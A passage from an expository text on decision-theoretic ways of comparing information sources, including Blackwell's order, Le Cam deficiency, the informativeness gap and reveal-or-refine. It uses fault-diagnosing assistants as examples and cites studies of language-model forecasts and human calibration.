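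An assistant that says "can't tell" about 99% of pumps and is right 95% of the time about the rest also ranks above A, but its guaranteed share is only 1.5%. It wouldn't dominate A however many answers are compared, because its divergence is lower than A's at t = 1/2. With two states, dominance for large numbers of answers implies the weighted ranking, but the reverse doesn't hold. With three or more states, neither implies the other.

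Rare but strong evidence is most useful to people who can wait for it. Suppose a buyer needs one used pump and sees several in turn, each equally likely to be faulty or sound. The buyer can't go back to a pump they have refused, and must take the last one if they have refused the others. With four pumps, the buyer gets a sound one 76% of the time with either assistant, and slightly more often with A. With five, the chance is 81% with D and 78% with A. As the number of pumps grows, the chances approach 95% with D and 80% with A. Kim and Obara prove a general version for recipients who can repeat an examination while the state changes. They assume that no answer is conclusive, that neither channel's extreme posteriors coincide with the other's, and that the recipient's initial beliefs are not too extreme. Under those conditions, K is at least as good as L for every sufficiently patient recipient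 if and only if L is a weighted garbling of K.

If K has only two answers and there are two states, the order agrees with Blackwell's, so it doesn't rank A and B. A is worthless to an owner with t = 0.9 and B is worthless to one with t = 0.25, so neither can guarantee any share of the other's value. Patient recipients don't all prefer the same source either. A is better for a buyer who waits for a sound pump, and B is better for a dealer looking for faulty pumps to strip for parts.

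## Measuring how far one channel falls short of another

Blackwell's order, Lehmann's order and the linear convex order all leave some pairs of channels unranked. Using a number to score each channel or to measure the difference between two avoids this, because any two numbers can be compared. But some recipients may disagree with the resulting ranking, so it helps to know whose payoffs the number represents.

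### Scores for a single channel

The best-known score comes from Claude Shannon, who measured uncertainty by *entropy*. For a recipient who gives a fault probability p, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the recipient is certain. A channel's *mutual information* with the state is the expected reduction in entropy from hearing the answer. A leaves the recipient with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, both of which have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so A carries about 0.28 bits. B removes all uncertainty a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves 0.92 bits, an average of 0.69, so B carries about 0.31 bits.

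B has the higher mutual information, yet the owner with t = 0.5 does better with A. Both can be true because mutual information measures a channel's value to a different recipient, a forecaster who must state the probability of a fault and loses −log₂ of the probability they gave to the truth. The forecaster does best by stating their posterior, and their expected loss is then the entropy of that posterior. B is useful to this forecaster because it sometimes lets them be certain and right, and the loss for being confidently wrong has no upper limit.

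The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for faulty, 0 for sound), so lower is better. It is the loss of the insurer who states a probability. When forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, the average Brier score is 0.160 for A and 0.167 for B. A is therefore better by Brier score, although B is better by mutual information.

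Both scores respect Blackwell's order, since adding noise to a channel never raises its mutual information or lowers its Brier score. Blackwell's theorem shows that averages of convex functions of the posterior respect the order, and Cheng and Kim note that averages of other functions don't. They also give a test for smooth scores of other kinds, which requires that relabelling the answers, or splitting one answer into two copies, leaves the score unchanged. Replacing a small share of one answer with another must also never raise the score. The share of correct answers fails this test, because swapping A's two labels changes it.

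One channel can score better than another on several measures without dominating it. Suppose Assistant E says "can't tell" about 60% of pumps, whatever their condition, and is always right about the rest.

| Channel | Mutual information (bits) | Brier score | Value at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| C (A over the bad line) | 0.07 | 0.228 | 0.075 |
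| E | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.100 |

E beats A on both scores, and it carries more information than A for every prior that leaves the state in doubt. Information theorists call such a channel *more capable*. But E is worth a third less than A to the owner with t = 0.5, because the answer "can't tell" gives them no information about the state.

Scores are more useful for ruling dominance out. A can't dominate B, because B carries more bits, and B can't dominate A, because A has the lower Brier score. A and B are therefore incomparable.

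### Le Cam's deficiency

K dominates L if some garbling of K reproduces L exactly. The statistician Lucien Le Cam asked instead how close the best garbling gets. To measure the error in one state, he compared two lists of probabilities by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If there are only two answers, this is the difference in the probability of "faulty". The *deficiency* of K relative to L is the error in the worst state, made as small as possible by the choice of noise:

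$$\delta(K,L) = \min_M \max_{\text{state}} \; \mathrm{TV}\big((KM)(\cdot \mid \text{state}),\, L(\cdot \mid \text{state})\big).$$

Someone with A's answers can approximate B by changing each "faulty" to "sound" with probability 1/2. They then call 40% of faulty pumps and 10% of sound ones "faulty", while B calls 50% of faulty pumps and no sound ones "faulty", so both errors are 10 percentage points. Keeping more of the "faulty" answers would reduce the first error but increase the second, so A's deficiency relative to B is 0.1.

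The best way to imitate A using B's answers is to change a third of the "sound" answers to "faulty". This gives "faulty" for about two thirds of faulty pumps and one third of sound ones, whereas A gives it for about 80% and 20%. Both rates are off by about 0.133, which is B's deficiency relative to A. In the picture of attainable behaviour, each deficiency is the distance from one channel's point to the other's parallelogram, measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps.

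The deficiency δ(K, L) is zero exactly when K dominates L. *Complementary Information Sources* proves that δ(K, L) equals the largest amount by which anyone's expected payoff with L can exceed their expected payoff with K, over all priors and all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. The proof that this amount is at most δ(K, L) follows the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem, in which a recipient of K adds the noise privately and acts as they would have acted on L. In every state, the probabilities of their actions differ from those under L by at most δ(K, L), so their expected payoff does too.

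The other half is that some recipient does lose this much. Suppose recipients have to name the pump's state and get 1 if they are right and 0 otherwise. If one pump in five is faulty, a recipient with A is right 80% of the time, no better than always saying "sound", while a recipient with B is right 90% of the time. If two pumps in three are faulty, a recipient with A is still right 80% of the time, while a recipient with B is right 67% of the time, no better than always saying "faulty". These are the two worst cases, with a loss of 0.1 from having A instead of B and 0.133 from having B instead of A.

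Anyone whose best and worst outcomes differ by 10,000 euros loses at most 1,000 euros per pump by using A instead of B, and at most 1,333 euros by using B instead of A. These bounds require a limit on payoffs because doubling the stakes doubles the loss. Shortfalls can also add up, so if K is within 0.1 of L and L is within 0.1 of a third channel, K may be as much as 0.2 short of the third.

van Rooyen's version of the guarantee fixes the prior and multiplies the deficiency by the size of the largest loss. Fixing the prior changes the deficiency, because an imitation error matters less in a state that the recipient considers unlikely. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) credits the guarantee on losses to a 1964 paper by Le Cam and describes his distance as the error in reconstructing each model from the other.

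That distance is the larger of the two deficiencies. If it shrinks to zero as the data grow, two statistical problems have the same properties in the limit, so statisticians can study whichever is easier. The distance is less useful for choosing an adviser because it is the same in both directions. It is 0.133 between A and B and 0.15 between A and C, but both deficiencies are needed to see that A dominates C and does not dominate B.

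*Complementary Information Sources* extends the guarantee to a recipient who chooses between several sources after learning their decision problem. If the sources are A and B, we can compare this recipient with someone who has their least upper bound, the channel with posteriors 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The largest shortfall is about 0.057. It occurs when the recipient can consult only one assistant but has to make two decisions about the same pump, one with a threshold of 1/3, where A is better, and one with a threshold of 0.8, where B is better.

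### The informativeness gap

The next measure is for a company that must choose one of several forecasting models for customers it doesn't know. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, consider models that give the probability of a yes-or-no event. If half the pumps are faulty, replacing A's answers "faulty" and "sound" with "80%" and "20%" makes it a calibrated predictor of faults.

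They define the *informativeness gap* of K over L as the largest amount by which a recipient's expected payoff with K can exceed their expected payoff with L. The recipient takes the stated probability at face value, and the comparison covers every decision problem in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. For calibrated predictors, the gap is

$$\text{gap}(K,L) = 2\,\max_t\,\big(S_K(t) - S_L(t)\big),$$

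where S(t) is the area under the distribution of posteriors from 0 to t, the same area that decides dominance when there are two states. The largest difference in A's favour is at t = 1/3, where the areas are 0.067 and 0, so A's gap over B is about 0.13. The largest difference in B's favour is at t = 0.8, where the areas are 0.35 and 0.30, so B's gap over A is 0.10. Both gaps are positive because the pair is incomparable. If one channel dominated the other, the dominated one would have a gap of zero.

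The formula needs only one threshold at a time for the same reason that the two-state test for dominance does. The limit on payoffs keeps the slopes of a recipient's payoff function between −1 and 1. The function is therefore a straight line plus a weighted sum of V-shaped functions |p − t|, with weights that add up to at most 1. The shortfall for the whole function is the same weighted sum of the shortfalls for the Vs, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst case is a single V.

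The V belongs to a recipient who gains p − t by replacing the pump and t − p by leaving it. The pump owner gains p − t by replacing it and nothing by leaving it. The difference in gain between replacing and leaving the pump is therefore twice as large for the first recipient, which explains the factor of 2.

Feng and colleagues show that the informativeness gap is also a relaxed version of the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest average distance we have to move the values of one distribution to obtain another. In the relaxed version, movements up and down from the same value cancel. To get from A to B, we can move A's 0.2 to 1/3 and split A's 0.8 evenly between 1 and 1/3, which average 2/3. The net shift is 0.133 up from 0.2 and 0.133 down from 0.8, so its average size is 0.133.

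The informativeness gap measures how much better one channel is than another, which Blackwell's order can't do:

| Channel compared with A | A's gap over it | Its gap over A |
|---|---|---|
| A over a line that swaps one answer in a thousand | 0.0006 | 0 |
| C, A over the bad line | 0.15 | 0 |
| An assistant that always says "sound" | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A's gap over B equals B's deficiency relative to A, and the same holds with A and B swapped. This is always true when there are two states with even odds and the predictors are calibrated, because both measures then reduce to the same V-shaped problems.

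Changing the base rate can change the informativeness gap, which uses the actual share of faulty pumps, but not deficiency, which considers all priors. For the fleet of new pumps, of which one in a hundred is faulty, A's gap over B falls to about 0.004 and B's over A to about 0.010. B now has the larger gap, although neither assistant has changed. Anyone who picks the predictor with the larger gap should therefore first check that its future customers face the same base rate.

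### Probabilities that don't match frequencies

Real models are rarely calibrated, and the definition still applies if they aren't. Let p be the stated probability and y the outcome, 1 for a fault and 0 for a sound pump. Feng and colleagues give a formula with a correction for miscalibration, and its terms combine into

$$\text{gap}(K,L) = 2\,\max_t\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_K\big[(t-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{p \le t\}\big] - \mathbb{E}_L\big[(t-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{p \le t\}\big]\Big).$$

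The expression inside each average is what a recipient gains by leaving the pump alone whenever the stated probability is at most t. This gain is positive if the pump was sound and negative if it was faulty.

The formula requires only a set of past forecasts and their outcomes, not access to the model or its inputs. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Feng and colleagues also show that two earlier measures are special cases. One measures how much a trusting recipient would gain if the predictor always stated the base rate, and the other how much they would gain if it replaced each forecast with the true frequency of the outcome when it makes that forecast.

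### Four language models as forecasters

Feng and colleagues tested the measure on forecasts of ten kinds of event by GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. Two of the events were rain on one day and rain on two days in a row. The rain prompt gave the model five weather readings and instructed it to use nothing else. The other eight were whether Bitcoin would close higher than the day before by a given amount, from 100 to 3,000 dollars or from 0.5% to 4%. Each model gave one probability per case. Comparing the six pairs of models on all ten events gave 60 comparisons.

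A pair of models is comparable at tolerance s if the smaller of its two gaps is at most s. It is strictly comparable, meaning one model is ahead, if the larger gap is also above s. At s = 0, which is Blackwell's standard when the forecasts are calibrated, comparable pairs were rare. At 0.05, more than 80% of pairs were comparable. At 0.1, nearly all were comparable and nearly 60% were strictly comparable.

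This is reassuring only if a gap of 0.1 is small. At that tolerance, A and B would count as strictly comparable, with A ahead, since their gaps are 0.13 and 0.10. But B is worth 500 euros per pump to the owner with t = 0.8, and A is worth nothing to them. With even odds, the gap between a perfect forecaster and one who always says 50% is only 0.5.

The tolerance is even looser for rare events. If an event happens with frequency q, the largest possible gap between two calibrated forecasters is 2q(1 − q), which is the gap between a perfect forecaster and one who always states the base rate. The rarest Bitcoin event happened about 6% of the time, so its largest possible gap is about 0.11. Almost any two calibrated forecasters of that event would be comparable at a tolerance of 0.1, whatever they knew. The models in the experiment were not calibrated, so their gaps could be larger.

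Sampling error also matters at this scale. The Bitcoin data cover about 400 days, so a frequency estimated from them can easily be off by two or three percentage points, and the formula doubles that error.

The gap can help when standard scores favour different models, as they did for forecasts of rain on a single day. Gemini had the better Brier score, 0.232 against Qwen's 0.252, but Qwen had the slightly better *expected calibration error*, the average difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency, at 0.358 against 0.365. Gemini's gap over Qwen was 0.215 and Qwen's over Gemini was 0.082, so Feng and colleagues favour Gemini.

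The curves also show that Qwen did better for recipients with thresholds below about 0.5, with its largest advantage at 0.23, and Gemini did better above that, with its largest advantage at 0.65. Someone who cancels a picnic at a 25% chance of rain would have done better with Qwen. The two gaps give the worst loss from choosing each model over the other, and a company that knows nothing about its customers could reasonably choose the model with the smaller worst loss. If it knows that most of them are cautious about rain, it should compare the curves at low thresholds instead.

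Neither model forecast well. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than Qwen's. The calibration errors were above 0.35, so much of the difference between the models probably comes from how misleading their forecasts were to someone who trusted them, rather than from how much information the forecasts contained. A recipient who had kept a record of past forecasts and outcomes could have corrected new ones before using them.

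Correcting forecasts automatically can make them worse. Feng and colleagues took six standard methods that adjust a model's probabilities to match past frequencies, fitted each on 45% of the records and tested it on the rest. After *temperature scaling*, which divides the log odds of every forecast by the same number, the original forecasts had a gap of more than 0.05 over the adjusted ones in nearly half the cases. After *histogram binning*, which replaces all forecasts in a range with one frequency, this happened in roughly 30%. Adding the gap to the quantity a method minimises reduced the harm, most clearly for temperature scaling.

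The experiment provides little evidence about current systems because its models date from 2024 and 2025. It also covers only yes-or-no events with one stated probability each. An assistant that answers in prose doesn't give such a probability, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

### Complete, sound and continuous

We might want a measure of the difference between two predictors to be *complete*, *sound* and *continuous*. A complete measure is small whenever the informativeness gap is small, a sound measure is small only when the gap is small, and a continuous measure changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. Feng and colleagues prove that no measure has all three properties if it must also work for miscalibrated predictors.

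The proof needs only two predictors. Suppose half the pumps are faulty. One assistant gives every pump a 50% probability of being faulty. Another gives 49% for every faulty pump and 51% for every sound one. A recipient replaces a pump when the stated probability is above 50%, and wins 1/2 for each correct decision and loses 1/2 for each wrong one. With the second assistant, the recipient is always wrong and loses 1/2 every time. With the first, they break even on average, so the first assistant's gap over the second is about 0.5.

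Soundness then requires a substantial measurement for this pair. Comparing the first assistant with itself gives a gap of zero, so completeness requires a measurement of zero. But the second assistant's forecasts are only one percentage point from the first's, and we can bring them as close as we like, for example with 49.9% and 50.1%, while the gap stays near 0.5. A continuous measure would have to approach zero as the forecasts converge, which contradicts soundness.

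The informativeness gap is complete and sound but not continuous. A tiny change in a stated probability can move it across someone's threshold, and the actual outcome may be the opposite of what the probability suggests. This problem disappears if both predictors must be calibrated. The area S(t) is then the average shortfall of the forecast below t, so moving the forecasts by an average of 0.01 changes S(t) by at most 0.01.

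Deficiency ranks the two assistants in the opposite order. A recipient who knows the table can read "49%" as a label that appears only on faulty pumps, so the second assistant reveals the state, dominates the first, and has zero deficiency relative to it. The rankings differ because deficiency assumes recipients know how each answer relates to the state, while the informativeness gap assumes they believe the number they hear.

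## Recipients the theorem does not cover

The recipients in Blackwell's theorem can have any prior, any set of actions and any payoffs. They don't have to share the adviser's beliefs or aims. But the theorem does assume some things about them. The proof relies on a recipient of K adding the noise privately to imitate L. For this to work:

- any other sources the recipient has must be independent of K and L in each state;
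- the recipient must know the tables;
- the recipient must update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected payoff;
- the answer must come all at once, and hearing it must not change the recipient's options;
- the recipient's payoff must depend only on the state and their own action, and not on what other people do.

Real people violate all of these assumptions.

### Recipients who know something else

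Private noise also explains Blackwell's result that adding an independent source to both channels preserves their ranking. Suppose B's errors are unrelated to those of A and C. An owner with A and B can randomly swap A's answers and leave B's alone, which produces the same pairs of answers as C and B. Anyone with B therefore does at least as well by adding A as by adding C. For the owner with t = 0.5, adding A raises the value from 0.125 to 0.175, while adding C doesn't raise it.

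Without independence, the ranking can reverse. Suppose an assistant always finds out whether the pump is faulty, but tosses a coin before answering. It reports what it found if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. It says "faulty" about half of all faulty pumps and half of all sound ones, so its answers are worthless to most people and A dominates it. But someone who knows how the coin landed can undo the swap and learn the pump's condition for certain. With t = 0.5, the scrambled answer is worth 0.25 to this person, and A is worth 0.15.

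The coin is the key to a simple cipher, but it is worthless alone because it has nothing to do with the pump. Blackwell's result doesn't apply because the coin and the scrambled answer are not independent given the pump's state. If the pump is faulty, the coin determines the scrambled answer. Ordinary knowledge can work the same way. If a manufacturer numbers its fault codes arbitrarily, an owner can learn nothing from the code "E4" without the manual, even though the manual contains no information about any particular pump.

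A noisy copy of a source can be more useful than the original if the recipient has other information. Suppose the owner can hear either A directly or C, which is A over the bad telephone line. A colleague who has seen inside the pump then sends a note saying only whether the telephone message was right. An owner who heard that message now knows whether the pump is faulty, but one who heard "faulty" directly from A, and learns that the telephone message was right, can put the probability of a fault at only 0.92.

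### Reveal-or-refine

A ranking that holds whatever else the recipient knows has to account for how the sources' errors are related, which their tables don't show. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, describe sources in a way that includes this relationship. Each pump gets a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the pump's state and number together determine each source's answer. For example, A could say "faulty" if the pump is faulty and its number is below 0.8, or if the pump is sound and its number is below 0.2. Another assistant with the same table could instead say "faulty" for faulty pumps with numbers above 0.2. The two would be equally accurate but would make mistakes on different pumps.

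Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, found the condition for a ranking of this kind, which they call *reveal-or-refine*. Each answer from the better source must either reveal the state or determine what the other source answers.

The condition is clearly sufficient. A recipient of the better source knows either the state, in which case nothing more could help them, or what the other source would have told them. This is true whatever other information they have.

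To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that one of K's answers leaves both the state and L's answer in doubt. Then K gives this answer in two cases that differ in both the state and L's answer. Imagine a further source that sends the same message in these two cases and reveals the state in all others. A recipient with L and this source always learns the state, because L's answer separates the two cases, but a recipient with K and this source can't tell them apart. The colleague's note works this way, since it reads "right" both when the pump is faulty and the telephone message was "faulty", and when the pump is sound and the message was "sound".

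A therefore fails the test against C, even when C is A's answer sent over the bad line, because A's answer doesn't show whether the line swapped it. An assistant that states a probability passes the test against a version of itself that rounds to the nearest ten percent. The word "reveal" in the test matters for Assistant E, which is always right unless it says "can't tell". An apprentice might say "can't tell" whenever E does and otherwise guess with 80% accuracy. E's "faulty" doesn't determine the apprentice's answer, but E passes the test against the apprentice because its "faulty" proves that the pump is faulty.

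This test will almost never rank two assistants from different companies, unless one of them gives conclusive answers. Considering only monotone decision problems doesn't help, because Brooks and colleagues show that Lehmann's order also becomes reveal-or-refine if it has to hold whatever other sources recipients have. But the recipients who make the test so severe need peculiar information, such as knowing whether a message was right without knowing what it said. An adviser with good reason to think that its customers have nothing of this sort can still use Blackwell's order.

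### Answers that arrive over time

A recipient who hears several answers in turn may have to decide when to stop listening. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example from a 1996 paper by Greenshtein in which hearing the weaker source first is better. In terms of pumps, suppose one pump in five is faulty. Failing to replace a faulty pump costs 10,000 euros and replacing a sound one wastes 1,000, so the owner's threshold for replacing a pump is a 1/11 chance that it is faulty. One assistant is right three times in four and another two times in three, and their errors are independent. The owner hears one assistant today and can either act on that answer or pay 200 euros to wait and hear the other tomorrow.

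If today's answer is "faulty", no answer from the other assistant could bring the probability of a fault below 1/11, so the owner replaces the pump at once. If it is "sound", the second answer is worth waiting for. Whichever assistant answers first, the owner leaves the pump in place only if both say "sound". But the stronger assistant says "sound" for about 65% of pumps and the weaker one for about 60%, so hearing the weaker one first means paying for the wait less often, which saves 10 euros per pump on average.

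This can't happen if the stronger source passes the reveal-or-refine test against the weaker one. More generally, Whitmeyer and Williams show that one stream of answers is at least as good as another for every recipient, whatever else the recipient hears along the way, if and only if it passes the test against the other at every date.

### Recipients who don't know the table

An owner with t = 0.3 should ignore B and replace every pump, because even after "sound" the probability of a fault is 1/3. This gains 2,000 euros per pump on average compared with never replacing one. If the owner instead believes every "sound" answer, they leave those pumps in place and gain only 1,750 euros. If a bad line then turns half of B's "sound" answers into "faulty", the trusting owner gains 1,875 euros, so they do better with a garbling of B than with B itself.

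Other recipients know that they don't know the table. Wang (2022), in *Informativeness orders over ambiguous experiments*, models them by listing several scenarios, each with its own table. A source that is better in every scenario may still be worse overall. Suppose an assistant always detects the pump's condition, but the installer may have swapped its two labels. Its answers are either always right or always wrong, so they reveal the condition to anyone who knows whether the labels were swapped. A rival that is right 90% of the time in both scenarios is worse in each. But an owner who thinks a swap is as likely as not learns nothing from the first assistant. The rival is better for anyone who puts the probability of a swap between 10% and 90%.

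Wang averages the tables. For any probabilities assigned to the scenarios, each source has an average table. One source *prior-by-prior dominates* another if its average table Blackwell-dominates the other's for all such probabilities. Wang proves that this holds exactly when every recipient finds the first source at least as valuable in every decision problem. The result covers recipients who can't settle on probabilities for the scenarios, including those who judge each plan by its worst scenario. It requires only that recipients rate a plan at least as highly as another if it does at least as well in every scenario.

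This order leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose a new assistant's error rate in each state could be anything from 0 to 25%, while everyone knows A's is 20%. Someone confident in the new assistant prefers it, and someone who suspects it is wrong a quarter of the time prefers A. Wang also gives a weaker order for recipients who all judge by the worst scenario, which ranks A higher.

These results assume that recipients stick to the plan they made before hearing the answer, or would still choose it afterwards. Cautious people may do neither. Consider an owner with even odds and t = 0.4, and the assistant whose labels may have been swapped since installation. Replacing the pump regardless of the answer has an expected payoff of 0.1 in both scenarios. After either answer, however, a fault is certain in one scenario and impossible in the other. An owner who now looks at the worst scenario sees a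 payoff of −0.4 from replacing the pump, so they leave it alone and do worse than if they hadn't asked.

Wang also assumes that recipients have a definite prior for the state and that the scenario doesn't affect their payoffs directly. Doubt about the prior alone undermines Blackwell's order less than doubt about the table does. Wang credits Çelen (2012) and Li and Zhou (2016) with showing that the order still holds for cautious recipients who consider a set of priors, provided again that they stick to their plans.

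*Prior-Free Blackwell* covers a different kind of doubt about the prior. Its recipient makes one decision for a whole population, doesn't know how common each state is, and sees how often the source gives each answer. An example is a manager deciding whether to recall every pump of a certain model. If A calls 26% of the pumps faulty, exactly 10% of all the pumps are faulty, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. C would call 38% of the pumps faulty, which implies the same 10%, so the paper's order ranks A and C equally.

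The frequencies of answers can still fit more than one population. Blackwell's alarm rings for all faulty pumps, half of worn ones and no sound ones. If it rings for 30% of a fleet, perhaps 30% of the pumps are faulty and the rest sound, or perhaps 60% are worn and the rest sound. The manager then judges each action by the worst population that fits the frequencies. K ranks above L in this order exactly when every change in the population that leaves the frequencies of K's answers unchanged also leaves L's unchanged. The order is useful only for decisions about populations, and an owner with a single pump would still much rather have A than C.

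### Recipients who react to how an answer looks

Relabelling a channel's answers one-to-one changes nothing in Blackwell's order or under reveal-or-refine, so stating the log odds of a fault instead of its probability should make no difference. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a preprint dated November 2026, reports an experiment in which a change of this kind affected what people learned but not the decisions they made with the answers in front of them.

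The researchers recruited 300 novices online to look at images of white blood cells and state the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. In the first phase, participants judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. In the second, they judged 100 more and saw the prediction of an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. In the third, they judged cells with no feedback or AI, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

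Each participant saw one of three displays in the second phase. The first showed the classifier's original probabilities, which it had learned from human probability judgments and which were too cautious given its accuracy. The second showed recalibrated probabilities, with the log odds multiplied by a constant to match the classifier's accuracy. The third showed only the classifier's verdict, "blast" or "non-blast". Apart from rounding to whole percentages, the original and recalibrated displays are one-to-one versions of each other, and both dominate the verdict alone.

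| Display | Calibration error of the display | Participants' calibration error before | Participants' calibration error after | Gain in participants' accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same | 3.0 |
| Verdict only | not applicable | 0.067 | about the same | 2.6 |

Calibration error here is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Only participants who saw the original probabilities became better calibrated. The gains in accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

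The likely explanation is that participants started out overconfident. They were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. The original display gave more cautious answers, and participants became more cautious after seeing them. The recalibrated display showed values of at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells, so it gave them no reason to change.

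The researchers also tested whether participants had learned which cells were harder to judge. They corrected each participant's judgments for systematic over- or underconfidence, then used Blackwell's area test to compare the distributions before and after exposure to the AI. In all three groups, the later judgments were very slightly more informative, with no obvious difference between the groups. The researchers had not preregistered this exploratory analysis, and they read the result off a graph without a statistical test. The analysis also compares the participants' judgments, not the three displays.

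Correcting the judgments first removes the improvement the original display produced. If a participant moves every answer closer to 50% by the same rule, someone who knows the rule can undo it, so the answers contain no more information than before. The improvement matters only to people who take the participant's probabilities at face value, including the participant.

Blackwell's theorem concerns decisions made by someone who has the answer and knows the table. The experiment measured later judgments about different cells, so it doesn't refute the theorem. It also used one task and one classifier, and tested people in the same session, so the effect may not last. But a company that chose between the two probability displays by Blackwell's order would have wrongly considered them interchangeable. The cautious display isn't always better, either. The preprint cites work by Vodrahalli and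 colleagues (2022) in which more extreme AI probabilities led to more accurate decisions while people had the AI's help, because they trusted it more.

### When other people matter

Information can also hurt a recipient because of how others respond to it. Suppose a pump owner who dislikes risk can insure against a 10,000-euro breakdown. With even odds of a breakdown, a fair premium is 5,000 euros. If A examines the pump first and the insurer hears the answer too, the fair premium becomes 8,000 euros after "faulty" and 2,000 after "sound". The average premium is still 5,000 euros, but the owner now bears a risk that the insurance was supposed to remove. The owner would have been better off with an assistant that says the same thing about every pump. Similar problems arise in many games, and when advisers choose their answers to influence the recipient.

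Other people also matter when recipients learn from each other. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2025) studies people who face the same decision one after another. Each gets a private answer from the same channel, independent of the others' answers given the state. Each also sees what earlier people did, but not the answers they got. One channel is *more socially valuable* than another if everyone in the line does at least as well with it, in every decision problem and every equilibrium.

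This is a stronger requirement than Blackwell dominance. The first person in line has only their own answer, so a more socially valuable channel must dominate the other. But dominance isn't enough, as Sato and Shimizu show with an example that also works for pumps. Several owners have bought pumps from the same batch, and either all of these pumps are faulty or all are sound, with even odds. Each owner has t = 0.65. A sharp assistant and a dull one have these tables:

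| State of the batch | Sharp: "faulty" | Sharp: "can't tell" | Sharp: "sound" | Dull: "faulty" | Dull: "can't tell" | Dull: "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| sound | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The sharp assistant dominates the dull one, because randomly changing three quarters of its "faulty" answers to "can't tell" gives the dull one's table. Yet every owner after the first does better with the dull assistant:

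| Place in line | Expected payoff with the sharp assistant | Expected payoff with the dull assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.070 | 0.045 |
| 2nd | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| 3rd | 0.137 | 0.154 |

With the sharp assistant, "can't tell" raises the first owner's probability of a fault only to 0.6, so they keep the pump. They also keep it after "sound", so the second owner doesn't know which answer they heard. With the dull assistant, "can't tell" raises the probability to 0.69, and the first owner replaces the pump. They keep it only after "sound", so if they keep it, every later owner knows that the batch is fine. If the owners could see each other's answers, everyone from the second owner on would do equally well with either assistant.

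Sato and Shimizu prove that one channel is more socially valuable than another if and only if people who see only each other's actions always do at least as well with the first channel as people who see each other's answers do with the second. This condition is very demanding because people who see all the earlier answers eventually learn the state, unless the channel is completely uninformative. To match them, people who see only actions need a channel that can push beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty in both directions. A channel with finitely many answers can do so only if, for each state, it sometimes gives an answer that proves that state.

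A dominates C but isn't more socially valuable, because none of A's answers is conclusive. If the first two owners replace their pumps, a third who hears "sound" from A may still replace theirs, and from then on nobody's action reveals what they heard.

Assistant E, by contrast, is more socially valuable than C because it proves each state 40% of the time, and the total variation distance between C's two rows is 0.3. Sato and Shimizu show that one channel is more socially valuable than another if it proves each state with a probability at least as large as the distance between the other's rows.

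## Informativeness and influence

In Sato and Shimizu's example of the pump batches, the first owner in line keeps their pump unless an assistant gives them a reason to replace it. The dull assistant gives them one for 70% of batches and the sharp assistant for only 20%. By that count the dull assistant has more influence, although the sharp one dominates it. Someone else might say the sharp assistant has more influence, because its answers do the first owner more good. So whether Blackwell's order ranks influence depends on which of several things the word means:

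- *gain*: how much better off the recipient is for having the answers;
- *range*: how closely the recipient can fit their actions to the state;
- *departure*: how often the recipient does something other than what they would have done anyway;
- *reach*: what an adviser who designs the channel can get the recipient to do.

### Gain and range

Gain is the value of the channel, and range is the behaviour attainable with it. Blackwell's theorem covers both, so the order ranks channels by both kinds of influence.

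Neither range nor gain is what people usually mean when they worry about an influential adviser. Range covers only possibilities, which the recipient may never use. Gain is measured in the recipient's own payoffs, so it counts an adviser as influential only to the extent that the recipient is better off.

### Departing from the default

An owner with even odds of a fault and t = 0.6 leaves the pump alone unless an answer raises the probability of a fault to at least 0.6. If an assistant always reveals the pump's condition, this owner replaces only the half of the pumps that are faulty, so the assistant is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the owner.

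A second assistant says "faulty" about every faulty pump and about 60% of sound ones. Its answers are a garbling of the first assistant's, because they can be produced by changing "sound" to "faulty" 60% of the time. The owner hears "faulty" about 80% of pumps, and the posterior probability of a fault is then 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, just above the 0.6 needed to justify replacement. So the owner replaces 80% of the pumps, but the channel is worth only 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02. If a breakdown costs 10,000 euros and a replacement 6,000, the garbled channel saves the owner an average of 200 euros per pump and the fully revealing one saves 2,000.

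For any owner who keeps the pump by default,

$$\text{value} = P(\text{owner replaces}) \times (\text{average posterior when they replace} - t).$$

Noise can raise the first factor while lowering the second by a larger proportion. Two sources can also have the same value but different factors. At t = 0.6, A and B are both worth 0.10, but A leads the owner to replace half of the pumps (0.5 × 0.2) and B only a quarter (0.25 × 0.4).

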